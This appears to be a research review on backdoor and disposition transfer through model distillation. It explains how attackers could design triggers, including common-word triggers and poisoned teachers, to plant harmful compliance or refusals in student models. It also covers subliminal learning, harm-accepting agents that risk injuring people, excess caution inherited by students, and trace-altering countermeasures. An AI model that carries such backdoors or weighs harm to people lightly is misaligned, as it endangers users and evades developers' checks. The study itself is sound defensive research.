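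Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, measured how many triggered prompts a student needs to learn its teacher's trigger. Their teachers refuse any request that ends with a certain short string, and each student was trained on its teacher's answers to 3,000 prompts. When none of the prompts ended with the string, students in all three model families tested refused no more often after the real string than after other odd strings. With 60 triggered prompts, a Qwen student with 500 million parameters still learned nothing specific to the string, but with 150, the student refused 95% of test prompts with the string.

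If we take 100 triggered prompts as a rough threshold, and assume that their number matters rather than their share of the data, the trigger would have to occur once in 400,000 words in the larger corpus and in one of every ten questions in the set of 1,000. An attacker who wants the backdoor to stay hidden chooses a much rarer trigger, and this also keeps the trigger out of the student's training data.

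The attacker could instead publish the teacher with a set of prompts, some of which contain the trigger. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a backdoor that makes a Llama model comply with harmful requests. With the trigger in 2% of the prompts, the attack success rate was 56.7% in students trained on the teacher's text, 61.7% in students trained on its probabilities for the same text, and 89.2% with on-policy distillation, where the student writes the responses itself. Text and probabilities gave similar results because the teacher's text already showed the planted behavior, which makes this close to training on a poisoned corpus.

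### The same answers as text and as probabilities

The two kinds of training differ much more when the corpus contains no examples of the planted behavior. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) taught two small teachers, one from the Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, to refuse with a fixed sentence whenever a trigger appeared. The four triggers were an invented word, two five-digit numbers and a set of three common words. The teachers refused 98.5% to 100% of prompts containing a trigger.

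Each teacher then answered 3,000 ordinary instructions from Dolly, a public dataset. One group of students trained on the text of these answers, and another learned to match the teacher's probabilities for the 1,000 most likely tokens at each position in them. The table shows the share of triggered prompts that the students refused.

| Student | Before distillation, common-word trigger | Text, common-word trigger | Probabilities, common-word trigger | Probabilities, other three triggers |
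|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.7 billion parameters | 0% | 3.0% | 69.0% | 10.5% to 17.0% |
| Qwen, 0.6 billion | 0% | 0% | 19.0% | 6.5% to 11.0% |
| Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 1.5% | 85.5% | 41.5% to 46.0% |
| Gemma-2B | 1.5% | 0% | 56.5% | 17.0% to 27.0% |

Students trained on text refused at most 3% of the time with any of the four triggers, about as often as models that had not been through distillation. The range usually quoted for students trained on probabilities, 19% to 85.5%, applies only to the common-word trigger.

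The results for the other three triggers are puzzling, because an invented word is very unlikely to have appeared in 3,000 ordinary instructions, yet students trained on probabilities refused 11% to 41.5% of prompts that contained it. The backdoor training must have changed the teacher's probabilities on ordinary prompts as well. This change was partly visible in the Qwen teachers' behavior, since they also refused about 5% of prompts without a trigger.

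The students may have learned to refuse strange prompts in general, not just prompts containing the trigger. None of them produced the teacher's fixed sentence, so Mansurov and colleagues had another language model judge whether each reply was a refusal. It agreed with human labels on 98% of 50 replies. Many of the refusals look like reactions to a strange prompt. Some students said they did not understand the question, especially when the trigger was the three common words, which made the prompt ungrammatical. In 14 of 60 refusals, the larger Qwen student named the trigger as an error in the prompt. The untouched models answered the same prompts, so distillation changed the students, but the researchers did not test prompts that contained a different odd word.

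This control matters because the Qwen teachers of Sumit and colleagues refused 99% of prompts that ended in the wrong string, although they had been taught to react to only one string. If the teachers in the other experiment were similarly indiscriminate, their students may have learned to refuse anything that looks out of place. That would still be an unwanted effect of the attack, but an attacker would be much less able to direct it. The null result of Sumit and colleagues for students without triggered prompts is also inconclusive because they counted only refusals in the exact wording.

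### Benchmark knowledge passed through the same text

Mansurov and colleagues also trained teachers on the questions of two multiple-choice tests, GPQA and ARC-Challenge (school science), and then had them answer the same kind of ordinary instructions. No test question appeared in the students' data, but students trained only on text gained an average of 4.8 points on GPQA and 3.2 on ARC-Challenge. Other students, trained on number sequences that the teachers had continued, gained 3.2 and 2.4 points.

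Some of this gain could come from additional training of any kind. To check, the researchers trained the smallest Qwen student on text from a teacher that had not seen the tests.

| Training text for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen student | GPQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3% | 50.0% |
| Answers from a clean teacher | 26.3% | 49.2% |
| Answers from a teacher trained on the test | 31.3% | 57.3% |
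| Number sequences from a clean teacher | 28.3% | 47.4% |
| Number sequences from a teacher trained on the test | 29.8% | 56.3% |

The ARC-Challenge results are more convincing than the GPQA results. On GPQA, guessing would give 25%, and the scores from the two teachers' number sequences differed by only three of the 198 questions, in a single run. The Gemma students gained almost nothing on ARC-Challenge. The researchers suggest that these students already scored too high to improve much, but the larger Gemma teacher scored slightly lower after training on the test, so it probably had little extra knowledge to pass on.

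It is also unclear how much of the gain is knowledge of science. The teachers learned to reply with a single letter, the same format the researchers later used to test the students, so a student may have inherited some skill at answering in this format rather than facts about science. The clean teacher had learned neither, so comparing against it doesn't separate the two explanations.

In either case, something passed through text that did not carry the backdoor. Mansurov and colleagues attribute this to how widely each property affects the teacher's output. Training on a test slightly changes the teacher's probabilities in many places, whatever the prompt, and these changes add up over 3,000 samples. A backdoor affects few places, and a trainer who never uses the trigger rarely samples from them. By this reasoning, a disposition that needs no trigger should pass more easily than a backdoor.

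### Triggers made of common words

A trigger can be made of common words instead of rare ones. Before testing such triggers, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, used logit distillation on Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions, to train students from six existing backdoored Llama 2 models. The backdoors were meant to make the models comply with harmful requests. With the trigger present, no student complied more than 5.7% of the time. However, four of the six teachers complied less than a quarter of the time themselves, so their students had little to inherit. The researchers attribute the weak transfer to how rarely the trigger words appear in Alpaca.

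Their own trigger consists of several words that are each common in the data a trainer is likely to use but rarely appear together in one prompt. Normal use of the teacher will hardly ever set it off. But prompts that contain one of the words are frequent, and they slightly raise the probability the teacher gives to the planted behavior.

A simplified calculation shows how such a slight leaning could be enough. Suppose the teacher's odds of refusing a harmless request are normally 1 to 10,000, and each trigger word multiplies them by 50.

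| Trigger words in the prompt | Odds of refusing | Probability of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 1 to 200 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 3 | 12.5 to 1 | 93% |

Suppose 750 of 3,000 prompts contain exactly one of the words. A text corpus would then include about four refusals to these prompts, too few to teach the student much. In logit distillation, the student can learn from all 750 prompts that one word raises the probability of refusing from 0.01% to 0.5%. If it learns this effect for each word separately, it may combine the effects when all three words appear, even though it never saw them together.

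De Muri and colleagues tested the attack with two planted behaviors, complying with harmful requests and answering in French. The table gives results for students distilled on Alpaca, with trigger words chosen from Alpaca.

| Teacher and student | Harmful replies without trigger | Harmful replies with trigger | French replies without trigger | French replies with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B to Llama 3.2 3B | 1.9% | 23.9% | 1.9% | 62.8% |
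| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | 5.1% | 25.3% | 1.9% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | 45.3% | 63.3% | 1.7% | 49.7% |
| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | 21.1% | 20.7% | 3.3% | 68.6% |

The French behavior passed clearly to the student in every pair, although the identical figures for the two Llama pairs may be a copying error. The evidence that harmful replies passed is weaker. The Mistral student was no more likely to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present, and the Qwen student had lost much of its caution even without the trigger, so both inherited a general fault more than a backdoor.

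Some of the French result may also come from prompts that contained the complete trigger. All three words occur together in 128 of Alpaca's instructions. If the teacher answered these in French 92% of the time, as it did in testing, the student saw about 118 French answers. That is more than the 50 to 90 poisoned examples that Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5.

But complete triggers can't explain the whole effect. The trigger words chosen for the conversation and programming datasets never occurred together in those datasets, yet students distilled on them still learned to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. When the researchers removed every Alpaca instruction containing any trigger word and then added them back in steps, instructions with exactly one trigger word accounted for most of the effect.

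The two studies are largely consistent. De Muri and colleagues tested only logit distillation. Mansurov and colleagues also tested sampled text, and the same kind of trigger, though designed to survive distillation, did not transfer through a corpus of 3,000 examples. It might transfer through a much larger one. With 800,000 prompts, a quarter of them containing one trigger word, the simplified teacher above would write about 1,000 refusals. But a trainer who checks final answers would discard those refusals wherever the question has a known answer.

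*Taught Well Learned Ill*, a study of deep neural networks in general, presents backdoors that stay dormant in the teacher and become active only in the student, even if the distillation data is clean. Testing the teacher for the planted behavior would not reveal such a backdoor.

### What a long trace might change

None of these experiments used long reasoning traces. Mansurov and colleagues cut off training examples at 512 tokens, Sumit and colleagues limited the teacher's answers to 128, and De Muri and colleagues used ordinary chat models. Fu and colleagues list long contexts among the things they did not test. Reasoning distillation mostly uses text alone, so the results for sampled text are the most relevant, but they may not hold for traces of several thousand words.

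A long trace is more likely than a short question to contain the trigger by chance. Suppose each of three trigger words occurs on average once in 1,000 words. A 50-word question contains all three about once in 8,600 cases, but a 4,000-word trace contains them about 95% of the time. If the teacher reacted to trigger words in its own trace as it does to those in the user's question, it would show the planted behavior in nearly every trace, and the attack would be obvious. An attacker would therefore need a rarer trigger or a teacher that ignores trigger words in its own trace.

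A rare trigger could still appear in the traces. DeepSeek's corpus of 4.3 billion tokens has roughly 3 billion words, so a string that occurs once in ten million words would appear in about 300 traces and about 4 questions. The number of traces would probably be lower, since a teacher solving mathematics problems has little reason to write an odd string. If the teacher did write the trigger, the rest of the trace might show the planted behavior, and the student would then train on the trigger and its effect together.

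A student that learned the backdoor this way may well not react to the trigger in a user's question. In the experiments of Sumit and colleagues, Gemma teachers trained with the trigger at the end of the prompt also refused 44% to 89% of prompts with it in the middle. Their students, which had seen the trigger only at the end, refused 85% to 88% of prompts when it was at the end but only 10% to 14% when it was in the middle. These students reacted mostly where the trigger had appeared in their own training data, so a student that saw it only inside traces might react mainly when it wrote the trigger itself.

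Long traces could also weaken the signal. The first few tokens usually determine whether a model refuses or which language it uses, and they make up a much smaller part of the training loss in a 5,000-token trace than in a short answer. But a planted habit that can show at any point, such as a tendency to skip checks, would have thousands of places to appear, so even sampled text might carry it.

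Reasoning corpora also consist largely of mathematics, where the common-word trigger did poorly. When De Muri and colleagues used a trigger chosen from Alpaca, the student answered in French 10.6% of the time after distillation on mathematics problems, but 62.8% after distillation on Alpaca. One of the trigger's three words occurs in only 7 of the 25,000 mathematics problems. An attacker who anticipates this would take words from mathematics data, but when the researchers added such words to a larger pool of triggers, the student answered in French only 0.8% of the time after distillation on mathematics. Distillation on mathematics also made students comply more often with harmful requests, whether or not the teacher had a backdoor. Students of a clean teacher complied about 20% of the time without any trigger, so the 24.0% measured with the Alpaca trigger is weak evidence that the backdoor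 passed.

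## Do a teacher's general tendencies pass through correct reasoning?

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tested whether correct solutions to ordinary science questions can carry a teacher's general disposition. Some students learned from a teacher that readily accepted harm to people, and others from a teacher that avoided it. The two groups' later choices about harm differed by up to 28 percentage points, even though the students and their teachers had different base models. However, the gap almost disappeared in one pairing, and the solutions were much shorter than a reasoning model's traces.

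### Subliminal learning between copies of one model

The experiment builds on subliminal learning, the transfer of a preference through seemingly unrelated text, which Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered and published in *Nature* in 2026. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues followed the same procedure in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). They used a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) to tell a model that it loves cats, and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to cats and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. When they asked the copy 50 questions, such as what its favorite animal is, it named cats more often than before.

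Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in code and step-by-step reasoning, and with misaligned behavior as well as harmless preferences. However, transfer was reliable mainly when the teacher and student had the same base model.

A simplified calculation shows why a shared starting point helps. Suppose the student has parameters $\theta_0$ and the teacher has $\theta_0 + \varepsilon\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the direction in which some earlier training moved the teacher and $\varepsilon$ is small. Let $J_x$ describe how the model's output on input $x$ changes when its parameters change. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $\varepsilon J_x \Delta$. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move in the direction

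$$d = \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[J_x^\top J_x\right]\Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta^\top d = \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\lVert J_x\Delta\rVert^2\right] \ge 0.$$

The last expression is never negative, whatever the inputs, so imitating the teacher on geometry problems tends to move the student toward the teacher on every other subject too. If the student starts from different parameters, its outputs differ from the teacher's for many other reasons, and the calculation no longer guarantees anything.

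Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how strict this condition is with small open models from the Pythia and OLMo families, some of which differ only in their random starting parameters or in the order of their pretraining text. Each student trained on number sequences from a teacher that favored a particular animal. The researchers counted the students that favored their teacher's animal more strongly than every control student, whose teacher had no such preference.

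| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different order of text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters and order of text | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer can therefore happen without a shared base model, but it is much rarer and weaker. The gains in the last column also include only students that beat the controls, so the typical gain is even smaller.

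Part of the signal may simply be how often each number appears. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which removed any information in their order, Pythia students kept 40% to 92% of the effect. OLMo students kept only 5% to 36%.

Developers often distill across model families, as DeepSeek did with its Llama and Qwen students. If the results for number sequences also held for worked solutions, most of these students would inherit little of their teacher's general tendencies.

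### Teachers trained to accept or avoid harm

Tang and Yen used data closer to what a trainer would collect. They made a harm-accepting and a harm-avoiding version of each of two open models, Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B (Mistral).

The harm-avoiding and harm-accepting versions trained on the same 22 short scenarios, each with two possible endings. In one, a planned change carries a 2% chance of injury. The harm-avoiding version learned to delay the change until the risk was gone, and the harm-accepting version learned to treat 2% as low enough to go ahead. During training, a disturbance in the model's internal activity pushed it toward the opposite ending, so it had to learn the intended one firmly. Another version trained the same way on neutral choices, such as whether to record distances in metres or feet.

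The researchers checked the result with ManagerBench, a test in which a model runs an operation and must choose between its goal and people's safety. Harm avoidance, the share of scenarios in which the model chose safety, was 50.6% for the original Qwen3-32B, 24.9% for the harm-accepting version and 56.3% for the harm-avoiding version. For the Mistral models, the figures were 36.8%, 21.2% and 48.0%. The neutral versions did not differ significantly from the originals. None of the versions changed significantly in knowledge, instruction following or how often they complied with harmful requests.

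The teachers then solved science, mathematics and engineering questions step by step. Tang and Yen started with 16,364 questions and kept those that every version of a teacher had answered correctly at least once, which left 6,943 for the Qwen teachers. They took one correct solution per question from each of three teachers (the original, the harm-accepting version and the harm-avoiding version). The three corpora contain the same questions and no wrong answers, harmful requests or refusals.

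The students were Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral's Ministral-8B and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B. Each was trained with LoRA for two passes over one corpus. No student shares a base model with its teacher, and even Qwen2.5-7B is from an earlier generation than Qwen3-32B.

In one test scenario, an AI system that manages delivery vans can keep its current routes or switch to routes that cut delivery time by 50% but carry a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. Two Granite students listed much the same advantages and risks. The one with the harm-accepting teacher chose the faster routes, noting that leading companies already accepted this risk. The other kept the current routes because it put its duty to minimize harm first.

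### What the students inherited

The table gives harm avoidance for all the students. The gap is the difference between the students of the harm-avoiding and harm-accepting teachers, computed before rounding.

| Teacher family | Student | Before distillation | Original teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 45.6% | 31.0% | 58.7% | 27.7 |
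| Qwen | Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 25.0% | 18.9% | 34.2% | 15.2 |
| Qwen | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 44.7% | 28.1% | 51.5% | 23.5 |
| Mistral | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 26.6% | 30.8% | 44.3% | 13.5 |
| Mistral | Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 11.3% | 10.4% | 16.4% | 6.0 |
| Mistral | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 31.0% | 30.3% | 30.7% | 0.3 |

With Qwen teachers, every student moved in the expected direction. The 27.7-point gap in Qwen2.5-7B is close to the 31.4 points that separate the two teachers, but it is the largest of three runs. When Tang and Yen repeated the training with other random starting conditions, the gap was 18.7 and 23.2 points in Qwen2.5-7B, and 18.6 and 16.7 points in Granite. The three-run averages, 23.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 19.6 for Granite, are better estimates than the headline figures. The effect went in the same direction in every run.

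Compared with how they behaved before distillation, none of the students of the harm-accepting Qwen teacher became significantly more willing to accept harm, and two of the three became more cautious. Distillation from the original Qwen teacher made all the students much more cautious, and using the harm-accepting teacher instead removed most of that gain. A developer who tested a student only before and after distillation would therefore have seen nothing alarming, even though the student was much less cautious than it would have been with the original teacher.

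The Mistral teachers had a weaker effect, and Granite showed almost none. Tang and Yen did not isolate the cause. Having the same developer does not explain the pattern, since Ministral-8B inherited less from the Mistral teachers than from the Qwen ones, even though Mistral built both it and the Mistral teachers. The Mistral teachers also differed from each other by 26.8 points on ManagerBench, nearly as much as the Qwen teachers did. However, the Mistral teachers were saved after only 10 and 12 passes over the training scenarios, compared with 24 and 30 for Qwen. Longer training may have left more signs of the Qwen teachers' tendencies in their ordinary writing, but nobody has tested this.

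Students of different teachers showed no consistent difference on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which test how models respond to harmful requests. After distillation from the three Qwen teachers, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 20.5% to 22.0% of HarmBench requests, up from 12.5% before. The similarity between students is expected, because the teachers' own compliance had not changed, so they had no difference to pass on. The results do show that a student can inherit one kind of unsafe behavior even when the usual safety tests show no difference.

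Harm-avoiding teachers also passed on some excess caution. ManagerBench includes scenarios in which only cheap property is at risk and the sensible choice is to proceed. Granite proceeded in 94.7% of them before distillation and in 81.7% after training on the harm-avoiding Qwen teacher's solutions. The students seem to have learned a different balance between goals and risks rather than learned to recognize danger to people more accurately.

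Evidence about actions is weaker. One experiment tests whether agents will use a harmful tool when the safe one keeps failing. Of the scenarios in which it used any tool, Granite used the harmful one in 74.7% with a harm-accepting teacher and 68.1% with a harm-avoiding one. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 30.6% and 25.5%. Both differences were in the expected direction but small, and Granite's depended on how the researchers scored scenarios that the model abandoned.

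Tang and Yen also replaced part of the harm-accepting Qwen teacher's solutions with solutions by the original teacher to the same questions.

| Share of solutions from the original teacher | Harm avoidance, Qwen2.5-7B | Harm avoidance, Granite-4.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31.0% | 28.1% |
| 25% | 39.3% | 35.3% |
| 50% | 47.4% | 38.2% |
| 75% | 49.2% | 46.5% |
| 100% | 45.6% | 44.7% |

With half of the corpus replaced, the Qwen student no longer differed significantly from one trained on the original teacher alone, although about 3,500 harm-accepting solutions remained. By contrast, ten edited traces changed most of a student's advice about VPNs, probably because nothing else in the corpus contradicted them. A disposition appears as slight differences across thousands of solutions, and solutions from a sound teacher counteract it throughout training. The replacement experiment kept the corpus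 size fixed, so it cannot separate the effect of the number of harm-accepting solutions from that of their share.

### The words on which the teachers differ

If two solutions to the same problem are both correct, the difference must lie in how the teachers write them. Tang and Yen looked for it in divergence tokens, a concept that Schrodi and colleagues had introduced for number sequences. Take a solution $w_1,\dots,w_T$ by teacher $A$ to question $x$, and let $P_A$ and $P_B$ be the probabilities that the two teachers assign. Position $t$ holds a divergence token if

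$$\arg\max_{w} P_A(w \mid x, w_{<t}) = w_t \quad\text{and}\quad \arg\max_{w} P_B(w \mid x, w_{<t}) \neq w_t.$$

At a divergence token, given the same text so far, the teacher that wrote the solution would most likely write the word that is there, and the other teacher would most likely write something else. About 2% of tokens were divergence tokens, or roughly 11 per solution. Most were articles, punctuation, formatting marks and other unremarkable text, and the 40 most frequent ones for each teacher include no term related to harm or safety. The same word can be a divergence token in one place and not in another. For example, "how" was a divergence token in 35% of its occurrences in the harm-accepting teacher's solutions but never in the harm-avoiding teacher's.

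Some of these words probably come from the teachers' training. The words that most clearly separated the harm-accepting teacher were "spread", "how", "rather", "round" and "highlights". For the harm-avoiding teacher they were "hold", "outcome", "held", "alone" and the fragment "re". Most of each teacher's words, or close forms of them, occur in the endings it learned from the 22 scenarios. One harm-accepting ending is to "round the risk down", and several harm-avoiding ones use "hold". The teachers appear to have picked up these words from seeing the same few sentences up to 30 times. That does not explain how the students learned to weigh harm differently, but a teacher whose disposition arose in another way might use fewer or different distinctive words.

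To test whether divergence tokens carry the disposition, the researchers trained new students with these tokens left out of the loss. The students still read the tokens as context but were no longer trained to predict them. As a control, the researchers left out the same number of other tokens, chosen at random.

| Student | Positions left out | Harm-avoiding teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Gap (points) |
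|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 58.7% | 31.0% | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random | 58.1% | 31.0% | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Divergence tokens | 51.3% | 31.7% | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | None | 51.5% | 28.1% | 23.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Random | 53.6% | 27.5% | 26.1 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Divergence tokens | 46.3% | 36.8% | 9.5 |

Granite's gap shrank by 59% to 9.5 points and Qwen's by 29% to 19.6 points, while the students' accuracy on new questions hardly changed. The Granite result is convincing because the new gap is well below the smallest gap in its three ordinary runs. The Qwen result is less convincing because the new gap lies within the range of 18.7 to 27.7 points that the student showed when only the random starting conditions changed. The random control suggests that Qwen's drop is real, but repeated runs would be needed to confirm it.

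A gap remained in both students. One likely reason is that the definition considers only each teacher's most likely word. Suppose that word is "so" for both teachers, but one gives it a probability of 80% and the other 55%. This is not a divergence token, yet the second teacher will write something else there much more often. Over millions of tokens such differences add up, and the students can learn from them. Leaving out divergence tokens is not a practical defense on its own, because finding them requires a second teacher with the opposite tendency, and a trainer rarely has one.

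Rewording the solutions did not remove the effect either. Tang and Yen had each of the three untrained student models paraphrase the Qwen teachers' solutions, then trained students on the paraphrases that were still correct. In every combination, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher remained significantly more cautious than the student of the harm-accepting one. The gap was 26.5 points in Qwen2.5-7B after paraphrasing by Granite, but only 3.7 points in Ministral-8B after paraphrasing by Ministral itself.

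The paraphrasing model also influenced the student. Qwen2.5-7B's harm avoidance rose 10.3 points from its level before distillation when it trained on the original Qwen teacher's solutions, but fell 14.5 points from that level when it trained on versions paraphrased by Ministral, the least cautious of the three models. A trainer who uses another model to clean a corpus may therefore replace one teacher's tendencies with another's.

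Many divergence tokens also remained after paraphrasing. When Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the solutions, 63% to 66% of the words from divergence positions were divergence tokens again in the new text, compared with 6% to 12% of randomly chosen words. A paraphrase preserves the order of the argument and much of its emphasis, which may lead the two teachers to disagree at the same words.

The disposition can pass to a student without any of the teacher's text. In an on-policy version of the experiment with the Qwen models as teachers, the gap averaged 7.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 9.1 for Granite over three runs. That is less than half of the average with the teachers' text. In the backdoor experiments, by contrast, more of the behavior passed through probabilities than through text. The training settings differed in several ways, so the comparison is rough, and the researchers tried only one setting.

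### Does a steering vector explain the transfer?

Blank and colleagues offer an explanation of subliminal learning based on steering vectors. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that, when added to a model's internal activity, shifts its behavior in some direction, for example toward praising cats. They computed the teacher's vector as the average change that the system prompt causes,

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big],$$

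where $h$ is the internal activity at a given layer, $x$ an ordinary request, and $s_{\text{trait}}$ and $s_{\text{neutral}}$ are system prompts with and without the preference. Fine-tuning on the teacher's number sequences installed a closely aligned vector in the student.

Further tests suggest that this vector causes the transfer. When the researchers removed it from the teacher's activity but kept the system prompt, the teacher's numbers passed on almost none of the preference. When they added the vector to an unmodified model without the prompt, that model's numbers passed on the preference. The vector's effect also predicted which preferences would transfer. For four of the 16 animals tested, neither adding the vector nor training on number sequences made the model favor the animal.

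This account also predicts that transfer between different models should be weak. Adding a vector changes a model's output about cats and has side effects on unrelated output, such as which numbers the model tends to produce. Filtering removes everything related to cats and leaves only the side effects. A student built on the same model can reduce its loss on them by learning the same vector, but that vector has different side effects in a different model. Blank and colleagues tested this with a Qwen and an OLMo model. Each model's vector reliably helped it predict its own numbers, but OLMo's vector made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

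The transfer from Qwen teachers to Granite may be ordinary learning from differences in wording too subtle for a reader to notice, which would resolve its apparent conflict with the point above. Unlike meaningless numbers, worked solutions can differ in what they emphasize. A harm-avoiding teacher may stress checks, limits or consequences a little more, even when it solves a physics problem, and any model that reads English can learn from that emphasis. The filter in *Imprinting* checked only whether the answers were correct, so it would not have removed such differences. The effect also survived paraphrasing, which fits this explanation. If this explanation is right, only transfer between copies of one model depends on side effects.

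One of Blank and colleagues' own results counts against it. OLMo's vector did not help predict Qwen's text, even when that text openly expressed the preference. Their vectors also represented animals and emotions, and nobody has extracted one from the harm-accepting teachers or their students. In the closest test, Tang and Yen started with the parameters of the harm-avoiding teacher's student and moved them step by step toward those of the harm-accepting teacher's student. The rate of harmful choices rose gradually, and a random change of the same size had no comparable effect. The two students therefore differ along a direction that controls the behavior, as a steering vector would, but the test does not show how a different model's text produced that difference.

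The training method may also matter. Blank and colleagues found subliminal learning only with low-rank methods such as LoRA and with optimizers that adapt the step size for each parameter, but Tang, Anand and Paulo found it in a small Pythia model without either. *Imprinting* used LoRA and an adaptive optimizer for all its students, so it is unclear how much a student would inherit if its developers trained all of its parameters.

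### Worked answers are not long reasoning traces

The solutions in *Imprinting* are closer to a chat model's step-by-step answers than to R1's traces, which include false starts and rechecking. Tang and Yen limited solutions to 1,024 tokens for one set of questions and 1,536 for the other. The harm-accepting Qwen teacher's solutions averaged about 540 tokens and the harm-avoiding teacher's about 565. The examples in DeepSeek's distillation corpus averaged 5,355 tokens, about ten times as many.

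If divergence tokens were equally common in long traces, a trace of 5,000 tokens would contain about 100 of them instead of 11. Tang and Yen suggest that their solutions had fewer divergence tokens than the number sequences in earlier work because a worked solution constrains most words, while a number sequence leaves the teacher free to choose. A trace in which the model tries several approaches leaves more choices open than a finished solution, so divergence tokens may be more common there. Stronger transfer is therefore plausible, but more opportunities to learn a tendency do not guarantee that a student learns it more strongly.

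The selection of questions may also have limited the effect, because a question stayed in the corpus only if every version of the teacher solved it within the limit. This favors easier questions with fairly standard solutions. On the other hand, the researchers built their teachers to be opposites. Two commercial teachers would probably differ less in their attitude to harm, but in many more ways overall.

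### A censored teacher whose students did not censor

All of these teachers acquired their tendencies in an experiment, but Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) studied a commercial model in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*. They work at the AI company CTGT and wanted to know whether censorship passes from a Chinese teacher to an American student. According to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, the teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash, refused politically sensitive questions or gave answers that favored China.

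The researchers asked the teacher 76 pairs of similar questions, with one question in each pair sensitive in China and the other not. Four models or raters scored its answers for censorship, and the score was 45.45 points higher on the sensitive questions. The researchers then trained students on the teacher's outputs to improve their financial reasoning. The students improved at this but censored no more than the original base model. CTGT has an interest in this result because it released a financial model from the project on the same day, though it also published the data and evaluations.

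The finding is consistent with *Imprinting* because the two teachers have different kinds of tendencies. Censorship of certain political subjects appears when a question touches on them, so it is more like a backdoor with a broad trigger than a disposition. It has little reason to appear in a solution to a corporate finance problem. Readiness to take risks, by contrast, could affect how a model writes about any problem that involves tradeoffs. Mansurov and colleagues likewise found that backdoors did not pass through ordinary text in their experiments.

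A null result also applies only to the student and training method that produced it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) studied number sequences from teachers that loved a particular animal. Some of these datasets had no effect on a student's preferences under the usual training, but the researchers could still recover the teacher's preference by searching for the system prompt that best explained the data. When they changed the training, for example by fine-tuning only the part of the student that turns tokens into vectors, the same kind of data did pass on the preference. Another developer who trained a different base model on DeepSeek's outputs, or used questions closer to politics, might therefore get a student that censors.

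## What happens to students when a model's owner alters its traces on purpose?

A model's owner may alter its published traces to stop competitors from training students on them, or to prove later that someone did. In small experiments, students trained on reworded traces solved far fewer mathematics problems than students trained on the originals, and students trained on traces with a planted signature showed the signature when researchers queried them. Most final answers in both kinds of altered traces stay correct, as in clean-label poisoning.

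Model owners have a strong commercial motive to alter their traces. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting its Claude models' abilities through more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic accepts distillation in general, since laboratories routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. According to The National CIO Review's *Claude AI Model Extraction*, Anthropic also argues that unauthorized copies may lack its safeguards against misuse, and has introduced countermeasures that make its outputs less useful for illicit training.

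The simplest countermeasure is to withhold the trace. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic show users a summary of the reasoning instead. It also cites leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that adds descriptions of nonexistent tools to the model's instructions, presumably to mislead anyone who trains a model on the sessions. The methods below instead give users a full trace.

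### Changing the words as the teacher writes

In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) alter the trace while the teacher is writing it. The owner can't know which model a competitor will train, so a small model, the proxy, stands in for the student. For every possible next token, the method estimates how much worse the proxy would become at a chosen task if it trained on that token. The software then draws the token from the adjusted probabilities

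$$\tilde q(w\mid c)\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\log q(w\mid c)+\lambda\,\Delta(w\mid c)\right),\qquad \Delta(w\mid c)=\big\langle \nabla\ell(\theta_P),\,\nabla_{\theta_P}\log p(w\mid c;\theta_P)\big\rangle,$$

where $q$ is the teacher's probability for token $w$ after the text $c$, $p$ is the proxy's, and $\tau$ controls how random the choice is. The proxy has parameters $\theta_P$ and loss $\ell$ on the task. Training on $w$ moves the parameters in the direction of the second gradient, so $\Delta$ is positive if that step would raise the loss. The owner sets the strength $\lambda$, and at $\lambda=0$ the teacher writes normally.

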